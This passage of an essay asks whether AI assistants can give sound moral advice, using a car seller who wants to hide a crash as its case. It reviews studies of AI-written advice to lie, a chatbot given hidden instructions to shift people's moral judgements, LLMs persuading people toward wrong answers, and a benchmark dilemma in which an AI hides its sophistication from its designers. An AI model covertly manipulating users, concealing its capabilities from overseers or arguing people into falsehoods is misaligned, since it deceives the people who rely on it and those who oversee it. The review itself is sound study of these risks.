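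This can explain why a lie seems worse than silence. A buyer who gets no answer knows she still has to find out, while a buyer who gets a guarantee has a reason to stop looking. The same reasoning counts against a seller who says "I never had any trouble with it". He has guaranteed only that the car gave him no trouble, but he chose those words so that she would stop looking. A white lie told as a compliment gives no guarantee among people who all treat compliments as a courtesy. The grandmother, however, asked a sincere question, and her grandson abused her trust, even if he meant to be kind.

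The murderer is awkward for this account because you do want him to rely on your word. Its defenders can say that he has no claim to a reliable answer when he is forcing it out of you in order to kill someone. This is close to Constant's view, and Kant objected that truth is not a possession one can grant to one person and refuse to another. The objection is weaker here because a guarantee, unlike the truth, is something one person gives another, and people generally don't think guarantees given under threat are binding.

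### Two common excuses

The explanations give the assistant different replies when the seller says that everyone does it or that no one was hurt.

| Why lying is wrong | Reply to "Everyone does it" | Reply to "No one was hurt" |
|---|---|---|
| It could not work if everyone did it | Your lie needs a buyer who still expects honest answers | You still took advantage of other people's honesty |
| The deceived person cannot agree to it | Other sellers' lies do not give this buyer a choice | She lost a choice, even if the car never fails |
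| It causes harm and weakens trust | Common lies do great damage, although yours adds only a little | You could not know that when you lied |
| The liar could not justify it publicly | Ask buyers as well as sellers | Let the person who bears the risk judge it |
| It abuses the trust it invites | You asked her to trust you, not the whole trade | She relied on a guarantee that you knew was false |

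If every seller lied about accidents, buyers would ignore what sellers said about them. "Everyone does it" would then be a better excuse, because the lie would deceive nobody, but the seller would also have no reason to tell it. He wants to say "No, never" because he expects this buyer to believe it. He may still be right that honesty costs him money when his competitors lie, and an assistant should admit that. It can then help him compete honestly, for instance by suggesting an independent inspection.

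The assistant also should not rely on asking the seller how he would feel if someone did this to him. Kant warns in a footnote that "don't do to others what you don't want done to yourself" cannot be the basic rule, because a criminal could use it against the judge who sentences him. The seller might say that he expects to be lied to and never complains. He would find it harder to answer the objection that the buyer has not agreed to those rules.

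The defence that no one was hurt has more force against consequentialists than against anyone else. According to the other explanations, the seller wronged the buyer when he answered her, so later good luck cannot undo the wrong.

### "Why should I care?"

A seller who asks this may have accepted every argument so far. He may agree that he is using the buyer and could never defend it to her, but still want to know why that should matter to him.

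Kant's distinction between two kinds of "ought" shows why the seller is so hard to answer. A hypothetical imperative depends on something a person wants, as when someone tells the seller not to lie if he wants to keep his good name. It appeals to a motive he already has, but it no longer applies once he is sure that nobody will find out. A categorical imperative still applies then because it doesn't depend on what he wants, but for the same reason it may not motivate him. An argument can establish that the lie is wrong and still leave him with no wish to avoid doing wrong.

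Kant knew that people do not always do what their reason tells them is good. He also admitted that, at this point in the book, he had not yet proved that a categorical imperative exists.

Philosophers disagree about whether an indifferent man has a reason to be honest. Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound thinking could lead him to it from motives he already has. A man who cared only about money might then have no reason to tell the buyer the truth, although we could still call him selfish. Korsgaard, following Kant, replies that he already treats his own need for money as a reason that counts. When he makes an exception of himself, he acts as if his reason outweighed another person's identical one merely because it is his. This is inconsistent, but people can tolerate inconsistency in themselves.

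The seller's sister would have the same trouble as a machine in persuading a brother who did not care, but few people are like that. Kant observed that wrongdoers usually accept the rule and allow themselves an exception "just for this time only". A seller who says he doesn't care may mean that he cares less about honesty than about the money. The assistant can look for something he already values, such as being a man of his word, and show him how the lie conflicts with it. Unlike a bribe or a threat, this appeals to something connected to what makes the lie wrong.

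### Verdicts, arguments or questions

Designers have proposed several ways for a machine to use such reasons, or to do without them. The simplest machine gives verdicts. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, describe an extreme version in which people obey the machine. They object that people disagree about which moral theory it should follow, that it may contain errors, and that people who let it make their moral decisions would stop making moral progress.

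A milder version bases its verdicts on the user's own values. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, describes a proposal of this kind by Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen. The user gives each value on a list, such as fairness or family, a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The machine rates how far an action upholds or compromises each value with a number *u* between 1 and −1. One natural way to combine the numbers is to add up the weighted ratings:

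score = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

Suppose the seller gives family a weight of 1 and fairness a weight of 0.2. Lying brings in money for his family (rated 0.5) but is completely unfair (rated −1), so it scores (1 × 0.5) + (0.2 × −1) = 0.3. Telling the truth has the opposite ratings and scores −0.3, so the machine recommends lying.

Klincewicz mainly objects that such a machine reproduces its user's faults. His example is John, a racist who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and does not report it. John may sincerely give fairness the maximum weight and still think that Chinese people don't count. Designers could add fixed moral limits, as Savulescu proposed in later work with Alberto Giubilini, but some of the seller's verdicts would then come from the people who set the limits.

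Klincewicz prefers a machine that argues. It would tell John that he should report the officer. If he refused, it would argue from premises he might accept, drawing on Kant, utilitarianism or another theory. John could still refuse, but he would have to notice that his racism conflicts with the theory. Klincewicz concedes that such arguments help only if John responds to reasons and cares about morality.

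For a man who does, this is a clear improvement on a bare verdict, but it has two weaknesses. A user who hears several theories can pick whichever suits him, and the seller might adopt utilitarianism only while it is convenient. More seriously, Klincewicz hopes to exploit the sometimes undeserved trust that people place in automated systems. He argues that his machine is not paternalistic, since it persuades people without coercing them and prompts them to think. But if John gives in because he trusts computers too much, the machine's reasons have not persuaded him.

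Lara and Deckers want the machine to ask questions instead. They model it on Socrates, who compared himself to a midwife because he helped other people give birth to their own ideas. The user proposes an answer to a moral problem, the machine examines it, and the user always makes the final decision. The machine might ask what he means by a word, whether he has evidence for a claim, or whether he realises that two of his statements contradict each other. It could also describe what the main moral theories say, warn him that he is too tired or hungry to decide well, and advise him on how to carry out his decision.

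*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) develops this design under the name SocrAI. SocrAI would be neutral about substantive values and require only good reasoning, including the ability to imagine how another person thinks and feels. When ChatGPT was already famous, Nautilus reported that some companies had approached Lara but nobody had developed SocrAI commercially. Today's LLMs can ask such questions if a user tells them to.

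A car seller who always puts himself first could answer every question without contradicting himself, and a neutral assistant would then have no objection to his lie. The method also works only if he is willing to answer. Lara admits that it will appeal only to people who already want to examine their lives to some extent, and the seller just wants a message written. The assistant cannot be neutral about whether to write it, since it must either help with the lie or refuse.

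### Believing it because the machine said so

Lara and Deckers want users to do their own thinking partly because they worry about moral testimony, which is taking someone else's word on a moral question. In most subjects, taking someone's word is sensible. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) give the example of a friend who can either tell you that it is raining or point at the window so that you see for yourself. Either way, you end up knowing it. They argue that in moral matters, only the equivalent of looking out of the window makes someone a better person.

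Suppose the seller discloses the crash only because the assistant told him to. He correctly believes he ought not to lie about the crash, and he has done the right thing, but he doesn't understand why it was right. If he sells a house with a faulty boiler next year, he will have to ask again, because he never saw that the car buyer was relying on him for something she could not check. Landes and colleagues take this point from Alison Hills, whose account of moral understanding includes being able to handle similar cases.

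Iskra Fileva argues that everyone has a duty to help their community work out what is right, so people who only defer are relying on other people's thinking without contributing their own. Robert Howell argues that a person who defers can act well without developing a good character, since he never practises noticing what matters. Landes and colleagues fear that heavy users of moral advisers would lose their moral skills, much as people who always follow satellite navigation lose their sense of direction.

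There are several replies:

- **The buyer benefits either way.** She needs an honest answer about the frame, and one that the seller gives out of deference is as useful to her as one he gives with full understanding.
- **Deference can be wise.** Paulina Sliwa has defended moral testimony, and a man who knows that money clouds his judgement has good reason to trust a more impartial friend. Fileva herself objects to deference in many cases but not all.
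- **Deference can come first.** Children accept that lying is wrong before they can say why, and most of them work out some of the reasons later.

These replies show that deferring can be better than doing wrong, but not that a machine should encourage people to defer when it could just as easily explain its reasons. A person who defers will also follow his adviser's mistakes, while a person who understands the reasons has some chance of noticing them.

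The assistant's words, like the moral message on a tea towel, can draw the seller's attention to a good reason whether or not the assistant understands them. But Landes and colleagues point out that the words must seem worth considering. In their example, a biologist laughs when a colleague asks, as his usual joke, whether she ran the right statistical tests, but she has reason to check when an expert in statistics asks the same question.

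A machine can act as an authority even when it asks questions. "Are you sure you want to lie to her?" expresses a judgement. A plain statement can also make someone think, if it gives him something to think about. It therefore matters less whether the assistant asks or asserts than whether the seller can check the considerations it offers him. Korsgaard's account of lying leads to the same standard. She says that if you think someone is acting wrongly, you may try to convince them by argument but may not use tricks or force.

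### A conversation with the seller

Suppose the seller asks the assistant to write to the buyer and say that the car has never been in an accident. It answers, "There's a garage bill here for straightening the car's frame, so I can't tell her that. She's asking because she has to decide whether to buy it, and she can't see the frame." The seller can open the bill, and he knows why buyers ask about accidents.

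He says everyone in the trade leaves these things out and that buyers expect it. "If she expected it, your answer wouldn't make a difference to her," the assistant replies. "You want to send it because you think she'll believe you." Only he can confirm this, and he probably knows it is true.

He then says that the garage did a good job and nobody is going to get hurt. The assistant admits he may be right, but replies, "The bill doesn't say whether anyone tested the frame afterwards. If you tell her, she can have it inspected. If you don't, she'll be taking a risk she doesn't know about." This reply doesn't exaggerate the danger, and he can ring the garage to find out more.

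Finally, he says he needs the money and asks why he should care about a stranger. The assistant has found one of his old messages in the same folder and replies, "When you bought this car, you asked the last owner whether it had ever crashed. What did you need to know?" He says he wanted to be sure it was safe and worth the price. "She wants to know the same things, and she's asking you. You'd probably get less if she knew, but she'd only be paying the extra because she thought the car was undamaged. I can write a message with the bill attached and help you work out a fair price."

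The assistant uses Kant's and Bok's ideas without mentioning either of them. It states the facts it has and asks about what only the seller knows. The seller might reject the comparison with his own purchase, perhaps because he never believed the last owner. Experiments are needed to show whether people in his position change their minds. If he still wants to lie, the assistant can refuse to write the message and let him decide what to say himself.

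## Whether a machine's arguments change minds and conduct

The assistant could succeed by convincing the seller that lying to the buyer is wrong or by getting him to tell her the truth, but neither guarantees the other. The seller probably already thought that lying was wrong, so changing his opinions may do little for the buyer.

### Advice before a private die roll

The most direct evidence about conduct comes from *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result. The payment rose from 50p for a one to £3 for a six, though only a randomly chosen tenth of the participants received the money. Since nobody else saw the die, the researchers could detect lying only across a group, by comparing its average report with the average of about 3.5 expected from honest reports.

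All but one of the groups first read a piece of advice no longer than 100 words. The researchers had asked 367 other people to write advice, offering some a bonus if a reader reported honestly and the rest a bonus if a reader reported a six. They then trained GPT-J, an open-source language model, on these texts and used it to write more. After removing unclear or incoherent texts, they kept 20 by people and 20 by GPT-J for each kind of advice.

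The table gives the results for people who did not know whether a person or a machine had written their advice.

| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| To be honest, by GPT-J | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| To be honest, by a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| To lie, by GPT-J | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| To lie, by a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |
| (Expected if everyone were honest) | 3.50 | 16.7% |

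Every group lied to some extent. With no advice, the average was well above what honest reporting would give, but the share of sixes was only four percentage points above its honest level, so some of the lies must have been modest, such as reporting a two as a five. Advice to lie raised the average by about 0.6, but advice to be honest made no detectable difference.

GPT-J's advice had much the same effect as the human advice, and participants who guessed which of the two they had read were right 50% of the time. Governments and researchers often recommend that AI systems identify themselves, but telling other groups the source of their advice did not change its effect. People who knew that a machine had advised them to lie reported an average of 4.61.

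An earlier experiment produced the same pattern. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) tested advice from an older model, GPT-2, in a two-player game with 1,572 participants. Both players rolled a die in private and earned money only if they reported the same number, with more for higher numbers. Players who reported first gave an average of 4.22 without advice, 4.22 after AI advice to be honest and 4.99 after AI advice to lie.

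### Why the advice to lie worked better

Money is part of the explanation, because lying already paid best, so most people would have had to give up money to follow advice to be honest but not to follow advice to lie.

Leib and colleagues think that people also use advice as an excuse. Participants rated over-reporting from 0 to 100. Among those who knew the source of their advice, people advised to lie rated it more justifiable than people advised to be honest (41 against 28), more common (76 against 67) and more appropriate (34 against 26). In a joint analysis of these ratings, people who found over-reporting justifiable or common tended to report higher numbers, but finding it appropriate made no separate difference. That fits the car seller's protest that everyone in the trade does it. He can hide a crash without thinking it right, as long as he can find an excuse. However, participants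 gave their ratings after reporting, so some may have called lying justifiable because they had just lied.

The same ratings show that what people judge appropriate can differ widely from what they do. People who had read advice to be honest rated the appropriateness of over-reporting at only 26 on average, but as a group they still over-reported.

Advice to be honest also had less to add than advice to lie. Someone tempted to lie has heard the case for honesty many times, and another 80 words of it will probably teach him nothing. Advice to lie is more surprising, and it suggests that at least one other person would do it.

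Reports also had less room to become more honest than to become less honest, because the average without advice was only 0.48 above the honest figure but 2.02 below the maximum. The best estimate is that GPT-J's honest advice had no effect, but the experiment cannot rule out a useful benefit. The plausible effects range from a drop of 0.28, which would have removed more than half of the over-reporting, to a rise of 0.31.

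GPT-J was a poor test of how well a machine can argue for honesty. It dates from 2021, and the researchers had trained it to imitate short notes by people with no special skill in moral argument. It could not ask participants questions or answer their excuses. It also could not appeal to the harm done to a buyer, because only the researchers lost money from the lies. A current LLM that discussed the frame with the seller might well do better, although he stands to gain far more than £3 from lying. The experiment is good evidence against relying on a brief reminder to be honest, but much weaker evidence about whether a conversation would work.

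The result for bad advice is more worrying. If a sycophantic assistant told the seller that a little discretion was normal, it would give him the kind of excuse that worked in the experiment. The argument would not need to be good, since a paragraph generated by GPT-J was enough.

### Conversations that shift moral judgements

Conversation with a chatbot seems able to change what people say about right and wrong. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 53 young adults in Hong Kong eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly. None of the descriptions involved a lie. Participants rated each scene from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the scene again. The chatbot discussed the behaviour for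 four scenes, and for the other four it discussed neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the scenes again.

The chatbot had hidden instructions to change participants' ratings. If a participant had rated a scene above 5, it brought up mitigating factors such as the pressure on the person in the scene. If the rating was below 5, it pointed to matters such as foreseeable harm. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. Average ratings of the scenes it tried to excuse fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the chat and to 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings of the scenes it tried to condemn rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though these figures come from only 26 people. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral chats.

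The chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so chance could produce a similar pattern. Participants had 13 seconds to give their first rating. Someone who hastily chose an 8 would probably choose a lower number on a second attempt, with or without a chatbot, and someone who chose a 2 would probably go higher. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An overall average for the neutral chats cannot show it, because the falls and rises cancel out.

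Teng and colleagues therefore separated the neutral-chat scenes with high first ratings from those with low ones. Ratings in neither set changed significantly over the five minutes, while ratings in the persuasive chats did, so regression to the mean does not explain the immediate effect. The effect after two weeks is less certain. By then the high ratings in the neutral condition had also fallen, while those in the persuasive condition had stayed roughly where the chat left them. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the fall in the neutral ratings means that some of the change that remained after two weeks might have happened without persuasion.

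Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. The chatbot had a modest overall effect on these ratings at first, but the effect had disappeared two weeks later, perhaps because the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality. Still, if a change in one moral opinion does not reliably spread to a closely related one, it may not spread to conduct either.

The chatbot never revealed its aim, and participants found it about as likeable and convincing as the one that talked about pets. If manipulation is hidden influence, the chatbot was manipulating them, even though its instructions told it to work largely through questions. The experiment suggests that questions can steer a user towards a conclusion someone else has picked, whereas Lara's Socratic assistant is supposed to leave the conclusion to the user.

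Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used longer conversations and a better comparison. They instructed the LLM GPT-4o to argue either as a Kantian, from rules that people must not break, or as a utilitarian, from the best overall outcome. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone once more.

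Every dilemma described a harmful act. In half of them the act did more good than harm overall, so the two kinds of ethics disagreed about it. In the other half it did not, and both rejected it. This makes it possible to estimate a person's two inclinations separately. If *a* is the share of harmful acts that the person rejects when the act does more good than harm, and *b* is the share they reject when it does not, then

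outcome-based inclination: U = *b* − *a*

rule-based inclination: D = *a* / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects 6 of the 10 beneficial acts and 9 of the 10 others has a U of 0.3, because the outcome changed their answer in three cases out of ten. Their D is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86, so they usually reject harm when the outcome does not decide their answer.

People became more inclined to follow rules after talking to the rule-based version, and more inclined to weigh outcomes after talking to the outcome-based version. In each group, the other inclination stayed about the same. Two weeks later, both changes were smaller but still clear. The difference between the groups had shrunk from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations in rule-based inclination and from 0.98 to 0.73 in outcome-based inclination.

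This experiment had no group that went without a chatbot. But the researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, so practice or regression to the mean would have affected both groups alike and could not explain the difference between them. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included people who judged the dilemmas alone. It confirmed the immediate effects but did not follow participants up. The lasting effect is therefore more convincing than the one Teng and colleagues found, though participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, and some may have remembered a conclusion without being able to apply the reasoning to a new case.

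Lyu and colleagues also asked the Americans about 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including compulsory vaccination, restrictions on guns and legal assisted dying. The rule-based version made people more inclined to follow rules, and people who were more inclined to do so were less willing to vote for the policies. The outcome-based version had no such effect. The researchers suggest that people who think in terms of rules are wary of endorsing a change that might be wrong. This is some evidence that a moral conversation can influence opinions on other subjects. But the analysis assumes that the inclination caused the opinions, and participants only said how they would vote.

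Direct disagreement can change answers too. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83 about two well-known cases. In one, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one other. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. Participants then read GPT-4o's arguments against their answers. About 32% reversed their judgement about diverting the trolley, and 37% about pushing the man.

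Older people tended to change their minds more often, but the difference was not statistically reliable. In the footbridge case, the older people who changed their minds scored lower on most tests of cognitive ability than those who did not. Trust in AI made no difference. People were more likely to change their minds if they had found the decision difficult and, in the case of diverting the trolley, if they had been less confident in their answer.

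Tamura and colleagues point out that they did not test counterarguments from a human, so they cannot attribute the effect to the machine. They also had no group that answered twice without seeing a counterargument. The experimenter reminded each participant of their first answer before showing them the case against it, and some may have changed their answer out of politeness. A third of participants changing sides is still a lot, but these are famously difficult cases. The seller's lie is an easy one, and if he already knows that it is wrong, uncertainty is unlikely to help the assistant persuade him.

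In all three studies, people lost nothing by changing their minds. A student in Hong Kong could judge the manager more harshly without giving anything up, whereas the seller would lose part of his price. The die-roll participants did have to give up money to be honest, and advice did not persuade them to do so. None of the conversation experiments measured whether people behaved differently afterwards.

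### Persuasion towards true and false answers

Some persuasion experiments do involve money. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and rewarded them for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the others chatted during the quiz with a person or with Anthropic's LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These partners tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, and the human partners earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

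| Quiz takers' situation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Worked alone | 70.2% |
| A person argued for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% |
| A person argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude raised people's accuracy more than human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and lowered it more when it argued for the wrong one. In a second experiment, another model, DeepSeek v3, raised accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6% when it argued for the right answer and lowered it to 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one.

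Part of Claude's advantage seemed to come from its confident style, including words such as "completely" and "totally". An adviser can sound confident whether or not it is right, so a confident assistant could persuade the seller to abandon the lie or to return to it.

The models' influence also faded during the quiz, while the human persuaders' did not. The decline was clear only when the models argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers sometimes stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After that happened, they went along with Claude about 60% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. People who catch a machine misleading them apparently start to discount what it tells them. A seller who notices the assistant exaggerating the danger of the frame may therefore ignore its next point, even if that point is sound.

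Quiz takers were paid for right answers, so they had a financial reason to be persuaded when Claude told the truth. When Claude misled them, it could exploit their wish to be right. By contrast, an honest assistant has to argue against the seller's financial interest.

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between LLMs and human persuaders. Results varied a great deal between studies, which suggests that the model, the subject and the form of the conversation matter. Of the 12 comparisons in the analysis, ten measured attitudes or how effective people found a message, one measured what people intended to do, and only one, from the quiz, measured actual behaviour. The literature therefore supports the claim that LLMs can change opinions about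 as well as people can, but contains much less evidence about conduct.

Machines may have most to offer when they supply facts. In Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief of their own, and GPT-4o used evidence to argue against it. After a short exchange, average confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by 5. The effect was about the same whether the researchers described GPT-4o as an AI or as an expert. They conclude that the evidence persuaded people, and that a human expert who could produce the same facts as calmly should do as well.

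The seller has no false belief about the crash for the assistant to correct. He may have false beliefs about other things, such as what buyers expect or how safe a straightened frame is. Evidence could correct these beliefs so that he can no longer use them as excuses, but it would not make him care about the buyer.

These experiments used models from 2024, and newer ones may be more persuasive. That would increase both the benefit and the risk, because a model that can persuade a seller not to lie can probably also persuade him to do so.

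### What reduces lying without AI

Honesty oaths are a useful comparison because they aim to change conduct with very little argument. In *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2023) ran seven online experiments with 7,566 people in Britain, the United States and Mexico. Participants played private games, including die rolls, in which they could lie for money, and the researchers first invited some of them to sign an honesty oath. The oath reduced the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.88). If 30% of people would otherwise have lied, a reduction of that size would lower the figure to about 25%.

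The effect is small, though fairly reliable in online games. An earlier analysis of many studies found that oaths increased honesty, but also found signs that researchers had published successes more readily than failures. Experiments outside the laboratory have given mixed or no support for the effect. The oath also had less effect when participants felt committed to a partner, with an odds ratio of 0.95 that was compatible with no effect. It may similarly have less effect on a seller who tells himself that he is lying for his family.

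Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that an oath works by making people feel responsible for what they do and by reminding them of the right choice just before they make it. It also appeals to their wish to be seen as keeping their word. Advice to be honest gives the same reminder but does not ask for a promise. This could explain why oaths reduced lying and GPT-J's advice apparently did not.

Another possibility is that the advice helped about as much as an oath, but the experiment was too small to detect the effect. Zickfeld and colleagues needed thousands of people to measure the effect of an oath precisely, while Leib and colleagues had about 200 in each group. A direct comparison would randomly assign people to an oath, a short text or a conversation with an LLM, and have them all play the same game.

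An assistant could use a promise in the car sale by asking the seller, before it drafts a message to the buyer, to sign a statement that he has told her about every accident he knows of. The request would prompt him to apply the opinion he already holds about lying to the sentence he is about to send, without giving him a new argument. It would also make it harder for him to treat the lie as a loose remark. He could see what the assistant was doing, unlike the participants whose chatbot had hidden instructions. The effect may be limited, because a seller willing to lie to the buyer may also be willing to sign a false statement.

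### Whether people are honest with the machine

The seller may lie to the assistant too. If he tells it that the garage's bill belongs to another car, the conversation about why lying is wrong may never start. (He may also hope that it will tell the lie for him, in which case its own honesty matters more than its powers of persuasion.)

There is some evidence that people behave worse towards machines than towards one another. *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies in which customers were more inclined to act unethically with an AI or a robot than with a person, and expected to feel less guilty about it. The researchers tested and ruled out other explanations, such as a belief that machines are worse at catching cheats. "Unethical consumer behaviour" is broader than lying, so the studies do not show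 how much more often people lie to a chatbot. But guilt helps keep people honest, and the seller would probably expect to feel more of it if he lied to his sister than if he lied to a chatbot.

How people see the machine's role also seems to affect their conduct. *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters* reports one field study and four experiments with imaginary situations, in which consumers were more likely to behave unethically towards an AI in the role of a servant than towards one in the role of a partner. It attributes the difference to moral disengagement, or switching off one's own moral standards. An assistant that writes a seller's advertisements and obeys his instructions is close to a servant, so he may find it easier to lie to than one he saw as a partner.

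Kim and colleagues found that humanlike features reduced the bad behaviour. A designer might therefore give the assistant a face, or have it tell the seller that his lie has hurt its feelings. If the assistant has no feelings, that claim would be the sort of lie about itself that people object to in a robot. It can remind the seller of the buyer instead.

Feeling less judged could also help. Boissin and colleagues note that people may be reluctant to admit doubt or a change of mind to another person, and that a private conversation with an LLM makes this less embarrassing. They were writing about mistaken beliefs, but a liar has even more reason to avoid losing face. If the seller's sister confronted him, he might defend the lie just to avoid the humiliation of backing down. With the assistant, he could delete "No, never", attach the bill and send the buyer an honest answer without anyone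 else knowing he had planned to lie.

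## Whether a machine's moral reasons are sound and guide its verdicts

An assistant could talk the seller out of his lie with a bad argument. In the quiz experiment, Claude persuaded people of wrong answers as well as right ones, so if the seller changed his mind, that would not show he had heard good reasons. The assistant could also give him a good argument that did not influence its own objection to the lie. Researchers have studied both possibilities by grading what models write about moral dilemmas and by changing a dilemma's wording to see whether the verdict changes.

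### Marking moral reasoning against a rubric

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy to write scoring rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. Each rubric has at least 20 criteria and was reviewed by a second expert. The experts weighted each criterion from +3, for a point the answer needs to avoid being badly flawed, to −3, for an error that makes it harmful. In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to go on after a climber shows signs of altitude sickness. An answer earns credit for considering that the others may be in danger if their strongest climber is ill, and loses credit for recommending that the team leave him behind with a colleague.

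An LLM judge, GPT-oss-120b, decides which criteria an answer meets. It matched one expert's marking slightly better than a second expert did. The score is in effect the share of the total weight that the answer handles properly:

score = 100 × (weight of good points made + weight of errors avoided) / total weight, ignoring signs

Suppose a rubric for the car sale gave +3 for noticing that the buyer is relying on the answer, +2 for considering the seller's need for money, and −3 for advising him to hide the invoice. An answer that made the first point, missed the second and avoided the error would score 100 × (3 + 3) / 8 = 75.

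Chiu and colleagues graded the reasoning that 14 models wrote before answering 500 of the dilemmas. The table shows five of the models, and the other nine came from the same developers.

| Model | Overall score | Relevant considerations identified (%) | Criteria for logical weighing met (%) | Criteria for harmlessness met (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 70.3 | 69.0 | 64.7 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 64.5 | 63.6 | 57.4 | 82.5 |
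| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 55.9 | 51.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.9 | 52.8 | 43.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.1 | 32.1 | 26.9 | 79.7 |
| Average of all 14 | 55.0 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 81.1 |

The criteria for harmlessness and logical weighing are not equally hard to meet, which weakens a sceptic's argument that the difference between the last two columns suggests models have learned to avoid bad advice without learning to weigh one consideration against another. In the climbing rubric, an answer could meet both harmlessness criteria by saying nothing, because they describe things to avoid, but it would have to make particular points to meet the criteria for logical weighing.

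In one dilemma, an AI could get its designers to approve new versions of it for mental-health counselling by hiding how sophisticated they are. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured honesty, but its reasoning covered the designers' trust and left out obligations to the patients who would rely on the system. A test that scored only the verdict would have missed this omission.

The best defence of the models comes from a check Chiu and colleagues made on their own rubrics. They asked experts to write careful arguments of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas. These scored 53 on average, and a second set that argued for the opposite conclusions scored 55. The models also averaged 55, with reasoning of similar length. The comparison is rough because it covers few cases, but it suggests that a score of 55 doesn't indicate incompetence, since few people would make 20 or more specific points in one short argument.

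The scores also depend on how much of its reasoning a model writes down. In several model families, smaller models score higher than larger ones. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in a company article also called *MoReBench*, suggest that larger models may leave more of their reasoning unwritten. They add that some developers release only a summary of a model's reasoning, which can hide its mistakes.

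In a separate set of 150 cases, Chiu and colleagues told the models which moral theory to use. The models averaged 65.9 for Kant's ethics and 64.8 for utilitarianism, but only 58.0 for Aristotle's virtue ethics. An assistant might therefore be better at explaining that the seller is using the buyer merely as a means than at explaining how the lie reflects on the seller's character.

### When nobody points out what matters

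Each MoReBench dilemma describes a conflict and ends with the question of what to do, so the model already knows there is a moral problem. But the car seller's assistant would have to find the problem in his files. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested this ability in six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. The models and a group of lay people read short stories and said which features mattered morally, how much and why, what they concluded, and what else they would want to know. In each experiment, nearly 600 other people compared the answers in pairs.

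The first experiment used 12 stories from published research. No model did worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks. Four models were better at identifying the relevant features, and GPT-4o was better at four of the five tasks.

For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 unpublished stories, removed morally loaded words and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 now did worse than lay people at identifying the relevant facts, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing them. No model differed reliably from lay people in the quality of its reasons or conclusions. Gemini was better than lay people at recognising what further information it needed.

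These differences are fairly small. The analysis gives each model a strength *β* relative to the lay people, and the chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to a lay person's is

P(model preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−β)

GPT-4o's *β* of 0.33 for identifying features in the first experiment corresponds to a 58% chance. Claude's −0.35 in the second corresponds to 41%.

The models lost their advantage when they had to find the relevant facts themselves, which is the important result for a sceptic. However, Kilov and colleagues changed several things at once. The new stories could not have been in the training text, lacked moral vocabulary, and contained more irrelevant detail. Any of these could have caused the drop. The comparison also favoured people, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer.

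In the second experiment, the judges rated professional philosophers no higher than other people. The philosophers may have been no better at the task, or lay judges may not recognise expert reasoning, in which case they may also have underrated some of the models.

### Asking models to write the rubrics

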